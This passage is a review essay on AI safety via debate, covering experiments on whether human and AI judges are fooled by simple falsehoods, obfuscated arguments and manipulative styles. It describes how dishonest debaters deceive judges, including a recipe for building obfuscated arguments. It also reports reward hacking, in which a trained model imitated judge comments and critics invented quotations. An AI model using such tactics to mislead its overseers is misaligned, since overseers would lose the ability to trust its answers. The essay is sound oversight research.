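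Comparing deceptive verdicts with and without an explanation gives better evidence. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points. Scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test did not predict how well people resisted the deception. The trivia items are less reliable, because one published example explains why a plane's black box is black and is labeled honest, although flight recorders are orange.

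Participants believed false headlines less when the AI's explanation, even if true, would not have established its verdict. People may therefore be better at noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow than at noticing that a stated fact is false. If so, this would help an honest debater answer the 90% argument in the medical test debate.

### Dense facts and ease of processing

These results are hard to explain by processing fluency alone. Stories and analogies persuaded people much less than a series of facts about melting steel or vaccine trials, but they should have persuaded them at least as well if people believed whatever was easiest to take in. However, the researchers did not measure how easy the messages felt, and a clearly written argument can contain many facts and still be easy to follow. Costello and colleagues describe the long replies in their 2024 experiments as dense with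 information but comparatively easy to read.

People's insensitivity to false claims also counts against the opposite view, that they check the evidence carefully. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The third is a mental shortcut, but it favours detail over simplicity.

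So a true answer is not at a disadvantage just because it needs many facts. But most of the detail in these experiments consisted of separate facts, each of which might persuade someone on its own. The experiments didn't test whether people are equally receptive to an argument whose steps depend on one another, such as the argument for the 9% answer to the medical test problem.

### What is missing without an opponent

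In all these experiments, only the participant could object while the AI made its case, and most participants probably knew less about the evidence than the AI did. An opponent might have exposed the false claims, but if a speaker makes 37 claims, an opponent might not be able to answer them all in a short turn. Experiments with one speaker can't show which effect would be larger.

The closest thing to a rebuttal came when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory had misled them, then corrected its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. People can therefore give up a false belief soon after a persuasive argument has strengthened it. But the researchers had told participants which side to trust, and the first AI had no chance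 to reply. A debate judge has to decide which speaker is lying while both are still arguing.

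## The argument that a simple falsehood beats a complex truth, premise by premise

If an honest debater has to explain something complicated and the opponent can offer a simple, intuitive falsehood, it is natural to expect the falsehood to win. The argument behind this expectation has five premises:

1. Judges give extra credit to claims that are easy to grasp or match their first guess.
2. On some questions, only the false side has such a claim.
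3. The extra credit survives an opponent's reply, time to think and a reward for the right verdict.
4. The honest debater can't make the truth equally easy.
5. Training rewards whatever wins, so AI debaters learn to exploit the judge.

If the first four premises are true, honest debaters would lose some debates that they should win. If the fifth is also true, AI systems would learn from those losses to argue for attractive falsehoods. The evidence for each premise comes from different experiments, and no experiment has tested them all together.

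### A presentation handicap

A small model shows how much the premises would matter if they were true. Let *p* be the chance that the judge picks the true answer. The odds of a correct verdict are then *p*/(1 − *p*), and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is zero when *p* is one half. In the model,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=E-H$$

where *E* is how strongly the evidence, as the judge understands it, favours the true answer, and *H* is a handicap from presentation. The handicap is positive when the falsehood is easier to believe and negative when the truth is.

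Suppose a judge would be right 70% of the time without a handicap, so that *E* is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. For *H*, we can use the effect of repetition on truth ratings, which Ye and colleagues estimated at *g* = 0.37. Multiplying this by π/√3, a standard conversion, gives about 0.67 in log-odds. The difference is about 0.18, so the judge would be right about 54% of the time.

No study shows that an effect on ratings of trivia carries over, even partly, to verdicts in a debate. The calculation only shows what would follow if it did. The table applies the same handicap to judges of different ability.

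| Accuracy without a handicap | Falsehood easier to believe | Truth easier to believe | Average, if each happens half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 75% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 82% | 68% |
| 80% | 67% | 89% | 78% |
| 90% | 82% | 95% | 88% |

Presentation does little harm overall if it helps the truth as often as it helps falsehood. When it favors falsehood, it does the most harm to judges who get little from the evidence, and can make them less accurate than a coin toss. The judge who would be right 70% of the time on the evidence alone would fall below 50% only if the effect were larger than about *g* = 0.47.

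The left side of the equation is also a natural way to score a debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) measures how far a method favours truth as the logarithm of the judge's belief in a truthful AI minus the logarithm of the judge's belief in a lying one. If those beliefs are 0.8 and 0.6, as they could be in consultancy, the score is about 0.29. In a debate the two beliefs sum to 1, so the score equals the log-odds of a correct verdict.

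Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, fitted a model of this form to people's verdicts, with a term for whichever side used a manipulative style. They found an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards that side. For judges who would otherwise split evenly, this is about 0.35 in log-odds, roughly half the borrowed handicap. A shift of that size would lower the 70% judge to about 62%. But none of the four styles they tested was simplicity, and two of them, jargon and extra length, usually make an argument harder to read.

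### Which claims are easy, and which side has them

There is good evidence that people find a claim more believable when repetition has made it familiar or when it matches the answer that comes to mind first. But printing a claim in clear type has almost no effect, and people who talked to an AI changed their minds more when it gave them many facts than when it relied on stories. One could object that judges like complexity at least as much as simplicity, but the argument needs only one kind of ease that makes claims more believable. The first premise is therefore credible for familiar and intuitive claims but not for simple claims in general.

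The second premise is easy to satisfy because it concerns only "some" questions, and the medical test problem is one of them. A better objection is that first guesses and familiar claims are often right, so people's tendency to believe easy claims may help honest debaters more than it hurts them. In the model, the 70% judge does worse than 70% overall only if the falsehood is easier to believe on more than about 44% of questions. Nobody knows this share for the questions on which people would need AI debate.

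The share could be higher than on ordinary questions, because first guesses are less reliable on unfamiliar technical questions and a dishonest debater can often choose which false answer to defend.

### Whether a reply, time or a reward removes the advantage

Most evidence for the first premise comes from people who heard no opposing argument, and signs that a claim is false sharply reduce the effect of repetition. Payment and more time seem less effective. Repetition still influenced people who were paid for correct answers, and encouraging people to take longer over the bat-and-ball problem helped little.

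The shift appeared in Liu and colleagues' debates even though both sides gave rebuttals and judges earned an extra 50 cents for naming the real culprit in a detective story. This is some evidence for the third premise, but the opponents never answered the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches and kept the other side's from the original debate. They also selected manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, which probably made the effect larger than a typical attempt would produce.

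*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people judged more accurately after reading a debate, so arguments can change first impressions.

An experiment with AI judges suggests when a reply helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming or logic problems, a second criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when there was a critic, treating the criticism as testimony to summarize.

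Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in these experiments, so nearly all the effect came from a single good critique. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and the judges were not people. Still, the pattern fits the bat-and-ball studies, in which simply telling people they were wrong often had little effect. The third premise is most plausible when the judge can't check the reply or doesn't try.

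### Making the truth easier to check

An honest debater has two ways to make a complex truth easier to understand. One is to restate the problem in a simpler form. Natural frequencies, for example, reduce the medical test problem to comparing 9 people with 89. The fourth premise is therefore false for questions that have a simpler form, if the honest debater finds it, but many questions may not have one.

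The other way is to break the claim into steps that the judge can check. In the prime-counting example, the judge only tests whether one number is prime and doesn't need to find the correct total plausible. If every debate worked like this, the final dispute would be between two small claims, and the judge would never have to compare a simple falsehood with a complex truth.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters and judges, many on physics problems, in which dishonest debaters found ways around this. They were evasive, or made a series of true statements that together implied something false. They also used ambiguous words and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. In the medical test debate, for example, "90% accurate" could mean in one step that the test detects 90% of ill people, and in another that 90% of positive results are correct.

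Rule changes dealt with some of these tricks. One let the honest debater make the final dispute about whether the opponent's claims support the conclusion. Another let a debater catch shifting definitions by questioning a copy of the opponent saved when it made a statement. The copy had no access to the later debate, so it could not tailor its answer to the part of the argument that had since become important.

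An expert's reason for believing something may still not break down into steps that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably 90% sure of far more things than they can prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. A radiologist, for instance, may recognize a tumour from having seen thousands of scans. Turning that experience into an explicit argument could take a very long time, and the argument might not resemble how the radiologist reached the conclusion.

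Judges also need to be more precise when arguments are long. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments about physics and found that less than half of the argument contained about 30 claims. In the largest disagreement they reached, one debater gave a claim a probability of almost 100% and the other gave it 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. When a decision requires that much confidence, even a slight preference for the other side's wording could affect it.

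### Obfuscated arguments, where the falsehood is complex

The most serious problem that Barnes and Christiano found, the obfuscated argument, is almost the reverse of a simple falsehood beating a complex truth. It is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few wrong steps that neither debater can find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

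They illustrate this with a debate over whether RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, citing a mathematical test for prime numbers and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without solving the much harder problem of finding the factors. The honest debater would therefore have to guess each time the range was split, whereas Bob in the prime-counting example could always name the half that contained an error.

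A judge could probably settle this dispute, because the honest debater can explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The honest debater had no such explanation in Barnes and Christiano's physics examples. The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's objection and claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge then checks will be correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

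Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and two are wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has about a 4% chance of finding an error.

Barnes and Christiano also explain how to construct such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defends it with another claim chosen the same way. If ten such claims were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 1 in 1,000. The argument would then almost certainly contain at least one false claim, but the debater wouldn't know which.

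Obfuscated arguments don't depend on a judge preferring easy answers. Even an unbiased judge couldn't tell the two arguments apart, so training people to resist their first guesses wouldn't solve the problem. This also means that making both sides argue at length and in detail won't always protect against falsehood.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, prover-estimator debate, which is meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to point to the mistake. The method works only if small changes in these probabilities don't change the final answer. This condition is hard to meet. For example, an argument that needs 100 independent steps is about 90% likely to be sound if each step is 99.9% likely to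 be, but only 37% likely if each step is 99% likely. When the answer is too sensitive to such changes, the method gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

### What debaters learn from an AI judge

The fifth premise is that an AI system trained with a judge's verdict as its reward may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. The opponent is supposed to prevent this by exposing the trick.

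Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether it does. They trained a language model on mathematics problems and used a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the trained model presented a solution and was rewarded if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, a copy of the model also wrote a critique and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge did not change during training and never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

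Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, the judge could still tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not collapse afterwards. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key determined the reward.

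This counts against a simple version of the fifth premise, because adding an opponent changed what won. But it worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. The word limit, however, also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

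Two of their other tests also support the premise. When they made the judge weaker, the critic learned to invent quotations and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. In the other test, they used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and the critic improved only slowly. It could learn to recognize wrong solutions, so it seems to have struggled to persuade the judge of what it knew.

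Other training results are less favourable to debate. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this is why the researchers weakened it by limiting how much it could reason.

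These experiments are only indirect evidence about human judges. The AI judge had weaknesses that people are unlikely to share, such as accepting a solution because it announces that the judge is convinced. People have other weaknesses, such as believing that positive test results are nearly always right, and a debater would have to discover these separately. The judge and the debaters were also similar models, whereas a person and a very capable AI could differ in ways that create new kinds of error. Correct answers are also more clear-cut in mathematics than in many disputes that people would want to settle by debate.

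The gap may narrow in practice, because people can't judge the huge number of debates that training requires, and Buhl and colleagues assume that developers would train a model to imitate human judges. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments wasn't trained this way, so their results are better evidence about how debaters adapt to a flawed judge than about how flawed human judges are.

### Random and systematic errors

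Training can work even if the judge is often wrong, as long as the errors are random. A judge who is right 54% of the time still rewards truth slightly more often than falsehood, so debaters learn the same lesson, but more slowly. If they could only count wins, the honest side's win rate would be two standard errors above one half after about 25 debates with the 70% judge, but only after about 500 with the 54% judge. A patient relying on a single verdict from the 54% judge would do little better than by tossing a coin.

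Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they do not average out. If judges are right only 43% of the time on some type of question, training rewards the false answer more often than the true one, and further training makes the debater better at defending it. The problem in the fifth premise is therefore most serious on questions where the true answer's disadvantage with judges outweighs the evidence for it.

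Debaters could also make such questions more common. Voudouris (2026) argues in the abstract of a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters steer 30% of their final disputes into that 1%. The judges will then be wrong in at least 30% of the debates, even though they are no less competent than before.

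Irving (2025) proposes a rule for this situation in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. One debater defends a statement, and the other may overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions, chosen in advance by a general test. The first debater wins only if the argument for the statement would still hold with the judge wrong on any share of questions that small. This protects against errors even if nobody knows where they are.

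The size of the permitted share is hard to set. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure the judges' error rate on questions without known answers. Irving replies that larger teams with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. The questions relevant to a dispute may also be such a small share of all questions that an opponent can overrule every one of them, so an honest debater could lose despite having a good argument.

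### What the safety case assumes about judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and has learned honesty through debate. Their sketch allows for some systematic error in human judges, but it depends on that error being limited and on the model that imitates the judges adding only a limited amount of its own.

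Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can look up the right answer. They say this might not be enough, because good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, researchers may not know about every bias, and nobody knows how low the judges' error has to be. They expect that getting good judgments from people will be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

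The sketch requires less of judges by excluding questions about values and covering only uses in which a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. Neither restriction rules out an intuitive falsehood about statistics or computer code. The authors suggest that debaters could be allowed to block types of claim that people often get wrong, which would help with a known error such as ignoring how rare a disease is.

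In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show that a simple method helps people check AI answers. They warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors. Their work is a reason to look for such errors in existing results too.

### Why a jury may help or make things worse

Several judges might correct one another's mistakes. The Condorcet jury theorem describes when a majority vote does better than a single voter. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its main assumptions: voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, and make their errors independently. If each of seven jurors is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least four are right is

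$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{7-k}$$

The table uses the judge whom the handicap reduced from 70% to 54%, and one who is right 45% of the time.

| Number of independent jurors | Each right 54% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 45% |
| 7 | 60% | 39% |
| 101 | 81% | 16% |

A jury therefore exaggerates its members' tendency to be right or wrong. An organizer can't tell whether adding jurors will help without knowing whether jurors are usually right on that type of question.

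Jurors who are right more often than not may still lean the wrong way together on some questions. Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, which contains the intuitive falsehoods, for an average of 60%. If their errors were unrelated, a majority vote of seven jurors would be right 71% of the time. These jurors reach only 63%, because voting raises their accuracy from 80% to 97% on the first half but lowers it from 40% to 29% on the second.

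Research on AI judges shows how much shared errors can cost. If *K* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the formula for the variance of their average error in *SLMJury* (2026) implies that they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In the *SLMJury* experiments, the best of ten three-judge juries was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Carro and colleagues found that going from three to seven AI judges brought no reliable gain either, though voting did help their human judges.

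Voudouris recommends juries as a partial remedy. They help when jurors' errors are relatively unrelated, but can amplify biases that jurors share. Seven gynaecologists from Gigerenzer's training session would probably have been a poor jury for the medical test problem, because most of the doctors at that session initially put the chance of disease far too high. Their agreement that disease was likely would have looked like strong evidence.

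## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Jurors who share a mistaken first guess can make a verdict worse, so it matters how often people misjudge actual debates and in which direction. Researchers have studied this since 2019, first with human debaters and later with language models. They have tested misleading styles of argument, prior beliefs, confidence and voting, mostly in small experiments with very different questions.

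### Physics puzzles and hidden texts

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which people played every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that debaters at first wrote short messages freely. Even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The team then aimed for rules under which judges would choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

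The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. In one, the reader has to say what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that much water, while the air weighs almost nothing. A judge could easily guess that the level falls, because the bubble seems to have been taking up space.

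Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters could reliably get right, with one clearly correct answer and no simple, decisive argument for it. The last condition makes the truth hard to explain, but none of the criteria required an attractive wrong answer. Judges could therefore fail a question because they found a wrong answer appealing or just because the subject confused them, and we can't tell which from their mistakes alone.

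The team also noticed that it mattered which debater chose how to approach the problem. The honest debater seemed to do worse when it could only attack a well-presented misleading case than when it presented its own. The team had not measured this, but the impression led them to require both debaters to present their own argument.

Later researchers gave judges a more obvious disadvantage by letting only the debaters read a text. Carro, Mester and colleagues summarize this work. Parrish and colleagues found in two 2022 papers that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that human judges benefited substantially from debates between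 language models.

These tasks test how well judges cope with missing information more than how well they resist a misleading intuition. Suppose the question is whether a character in a story left home willingly. A judge who hasn't read the story has little reason to prefer either answer, and an accurate quotation may settle it. In the medical test debate, the judge has all the figures from the start but is drawn to 90%. Judges' success with hidden texts is therefore weak evidence that a debate would correct this judge.

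### Detective stories with one side rewritten

Liu and colleagues tested whether the way one side argues can change people's verdicts. They used four short mysteries with known solutions, about a missing quarterback, necklace, briefcase and trophy. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of the original story had most suspected, according to their votes, so the false answer was tempting.

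Each debate had six speeches. Both sides described the case, then argued for their accusation, then rebutted each other. The judges saw only the debate, not the story. For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 altered ones, in which either the true or the false side used one of four manipulative styles. Each of 369 people judged one of the 68 debates.

| Style of the altered side | Estimated shift towards that side |
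|---|---|
| Keeps returning to a fact from its opening speech | 9.2 points |
| Uses fallacies, such as pretending there are only two possibilities | 7.1 points |
| Uses legal and technical jargon | 7.2 points |
| Speaks at greater length and adds another reason | 11.1 points |

Across all styles, judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when it was the altered side, and 49.7% of the time when its opponent was. The average shift towards the altered side is half the difference:

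$$\frac{66.9-49.7}{2}=8.6\text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The researchers altered the true side as often as the false side, so the shift shows that style influenced judges, but not that it favoured the false side.

No single style had a statistically significant effect, but only about 74 people judged each one, and a sample of that size would detect a shift of 8.6 points only about a third of the time. The results therefore don't show that any style is harmless, and the differences between the styles are too small to rank them.

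The average effect may not apply equally to both speakers. In the plain debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker. Using a manipulative style did not raise the first speaker's share, but it raised the second speaker's from 29% to 50%. Such a style might mainly help a side that would otherwise lose. But only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this pattern needs another test.

The 8.6-point figure is probably too high, because the debates were chosen for having already swayed an AI judge. The length style also changed the content of the argument as well as its presentation. It added another reason with supporting facts, so a judge who gave that side more credit may have been reasoning well.

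If judges generally preferred the simpler case, jargon and length should have hurt the side that used them. The estimates suggest that they helped instead, although neither estimate is reliable on its own.

### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker.

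Their design can't establish that, because they never changed the speaking order within a story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the briefcase and trophy stories. Comparing the two orders therefore also means comparing different stories, and judges may have found the briefcase and trophy stories harder.

Six AI judges did not find the briefcase and trophy stories harder. On the plain debates, they were right in 8 of 12 verdicts about those two stories, and in 5 of 12 about the quarterback and necklace. But people and AI judges may find different cases difficult, and four stories are too few to decide between the explanations. Earlier work by Carro and colleagues had suggested the opposite bias, in favour of whoever speaks second. Researchers could settle which explanation is right by having each story judged in both orders.

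The judges' overall accuracy may be the more worrying result. Across both speaking orders, they were right about 52% of the time, and they did no better in the plain debates. So even without a manipulative style, judges of these mysteries did about as well as a coin toss, perhaps because the innocent suspects were so tempting. The researchers did not ask for a verdict before the debate, so we can't tell whether reading it helped.

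### What judges noticed

People were poor at spotting the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read an altered debate reported some biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% of those who had read an altered debate correctly named the altered side, and 11% identified the style.

Judges who correctly identified the manipulative side had chosen it less often than other judges had (48% against 63%). This might mean that noticing a trick helps people resist it. But judges were asked about bias after they gave their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who identified the manipulative side were about as accurate as the others (52% against 51%). Distrusting a manipulative speaker helps only when that speaker is wrong, and in this experiment the speaker was right half the time.

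Neither confidence nor experience was a sign of a better judge. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Those who had judged debates before were no more accurate, and those who knew the manipulative style by name were persuaded by it as often as everyone else.

The necklace story comes closest to a contest between an intuitive falsehood and a less obvious truth. The innocent suspect was a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets, an obvious place to hide a necklace. The thief was a quiet guest whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet, but a judge has to work out who walked where to see why the marks matter.

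Among judges of this story who explained their verdict, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to such evidence might help. The figures support this only weakly. The heel marks point to the thief and the pockets to the colonel, so a judge who had settled on the thief for any reason would probably mention the marks. In the quarterback story, people who cited physical evidence were right slightly less often than the rest (63% against 76%).

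### Starting beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues measured what people believed before and after a debate. They chose ten developments in science and technology that the public may know little about, such as the 3D printing of human organs and supercomputers that perform a billion billion calculations per second. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one.

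They then chose between two more specific statements. In the supersonic example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded research into such flights and gave up after concluding they were not viable. People's general beliefs predicted their specific answers about two-thirds of the time.

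Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the specific statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. They wrote at the same time, and the researchers swapped the order in which their arguments appeared. Speaking order is therefore less likely to explain these results than those of the detective debates. In consultancy, participants could question a single copy, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

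| Format and starting general belief | Participants | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, wrong belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 23 changed their answer, and 19 of those changed to the right one. More people changed their answer after consultancy (34 of 80), but only 16 of them changed to the right one. We would expect this if many people simply followed a speaker who was as likely to be wrong as right.

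By these counts, debate judges gained about 19 percentage points more in accuracy than consultancy judges, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2 to 36 points, so the advantage of debate could be large or very small. Debate also may not have left judges more accurate than a coin toss. Their final accuracy was 57.6%, with an interval of about 48% to 68%, and much of their improvement came from starting below chance, at 41.3%.

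People with a wrong general belief improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, though they also had the most room to improve. The groups are too small for either group's change to be statistically significant by itself. Even after a debate with an honest opponent, people who started with the wrong belief were still wrong more often than right.

The dishonest debater's job may have been harder because each debater's arguments had to fit the matching general statement. This meant the dishonest debater could not admit that supersonic passenger aircraft had existed. In one debate, it argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist, and the honest debater could reply by pointing to Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. The dishonest debater might have been more convincing if it had been free to accept that Concorde flew and mislead the judge only about American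 policy.

To test whether people had learned something more general, the researchers had another 89 people answer a different question on the same topic after the debate. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they answered before the debate. The result was not reliably above chance, so it is unclear whether a correction on one point carries over to others.

The sample and the questions also limit what these results show. The researchers recruited about 690 people through an online platform, all with English as their first language, and analysed 507 responses. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and where necessary removed responses at random to balance the number of people holding each starting belief. They wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them. The questions were difficult because the subjects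 were unfamiliar, not because the true answer required many steps.

### Contested subjects

People knew little about these subjects, and the researchers expected them to hold fairly weak beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many already had firm views. It compared judges who held mainstream beliefs with judges who were sceptical of those beliefs.

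Carro and colleagues report that debate also worked better than consultancy in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Human judges gained less there than in Carro and colleagues' own experiment, but they had started out more accurate and so had less to correct. Firmer beliefs could also have made them harder to persuade. The two experiments differed in too many ways to separate these explanations. They used different debaters and claims, and each person in Carro and colleagues' experiment judged only one debate.

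### Confident verdicts

In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Carro and colleagues, however, found that confident verdicts were more accurate than average. When they pooled verdicts given straight after a debate, 61.3% were correct overall, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 and 75.0% of those with at least 85.

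The experiments may conflict because they used different kinds of false answers. A suspect whom many readers had wrongly accused could make judges both confident and mistaken. A false claim about an unfamiliar technology might leave judges unsure, so those who were confident would more often have known or learned something. If so, confidence would be least useful on the questions where an intuitive falsehood is most dangerous. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

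Even where confidence is informative, an organizer who accepted only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 would have kept about 28% of them and needed another way to settle the rest.

Changes in judges' confidence and accuracy also depended on the format. In consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. In debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy improved. Hearing a single speaker therefore made people more confident but not more accurate, much as reading longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers.

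### Votes and discussions

The same research team examined whether several judges do better than one. After the experiment, they formed 72 groups of three people who had seen the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

When votes were weighted by confidence, 47 groups were right (65.3%), compared with 45 (62.5%) under a simple majority. A difference of two groups is no evidence that weighting works better, but it is a reasonable idea to test further.

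The accuracy of a group's vote still depended on its members' starting beliefs. The weighted vote after the debate was right 86.1% of the time when most members had started with the correct general belief, but only 44.4% of the time when most had started with the wrong one.

These people never met, so the researchers also tested real discussion. After reading a debate, small groups talked online for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person read a debate and then discussed the question with two AI systems, one defending each statement, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither kind of discussion reliably changed accuracy.

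### Judges who already trust the AI system

In most of these experiments, the judge had no reason to think one side was more likely to be right. In practice, a judge may know which answer the AI system itself gave and that the system is usually correct. Recchia and colleagues studied whether people who know this can still catch the system's mistakes. They were concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

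They began with an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter than those that ended in a wrong one (an average of 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6), and people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. Many participants had described questioning the model closely, which suggested that they were finding its errors, but the transcripts suggested a simpler explanation.

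Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy is enough to beat both the person and the model working alone, even if the person can't judge the model's arguments. But it becomes useless as oversight once the model knows more than the person about everything, because the person would then accept every answer, including the wrong ones. People may have had longer conversations about harder questions, so the transcripts don't prove that they used this strategy.

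In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers had 192 people answer difficult two-choice questions with help from an early version of ChatGPT's underlying model. Half also read a short debate in which the model argued once for each answer.

| Who answered | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People with the model's help | 69% |
| People with the model's help and a one-turn debate | 73% |

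People without the debate did reliably worse than the model alone. Those with the debate did about as well as the model, so they would have done about as well by accepting all its answers. These debates had no rebuttals and came from a weak model by current standards, so they don't show that longer debates would fail. They do show that a debate should help people do better than they would by trusting the AI system, as well as better than they would unaided.

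In the main experiment, which did not involve a debate, 106 freelancers considered up to 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each question and could check it online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. The suggestions gave no overall advantage. After doing their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

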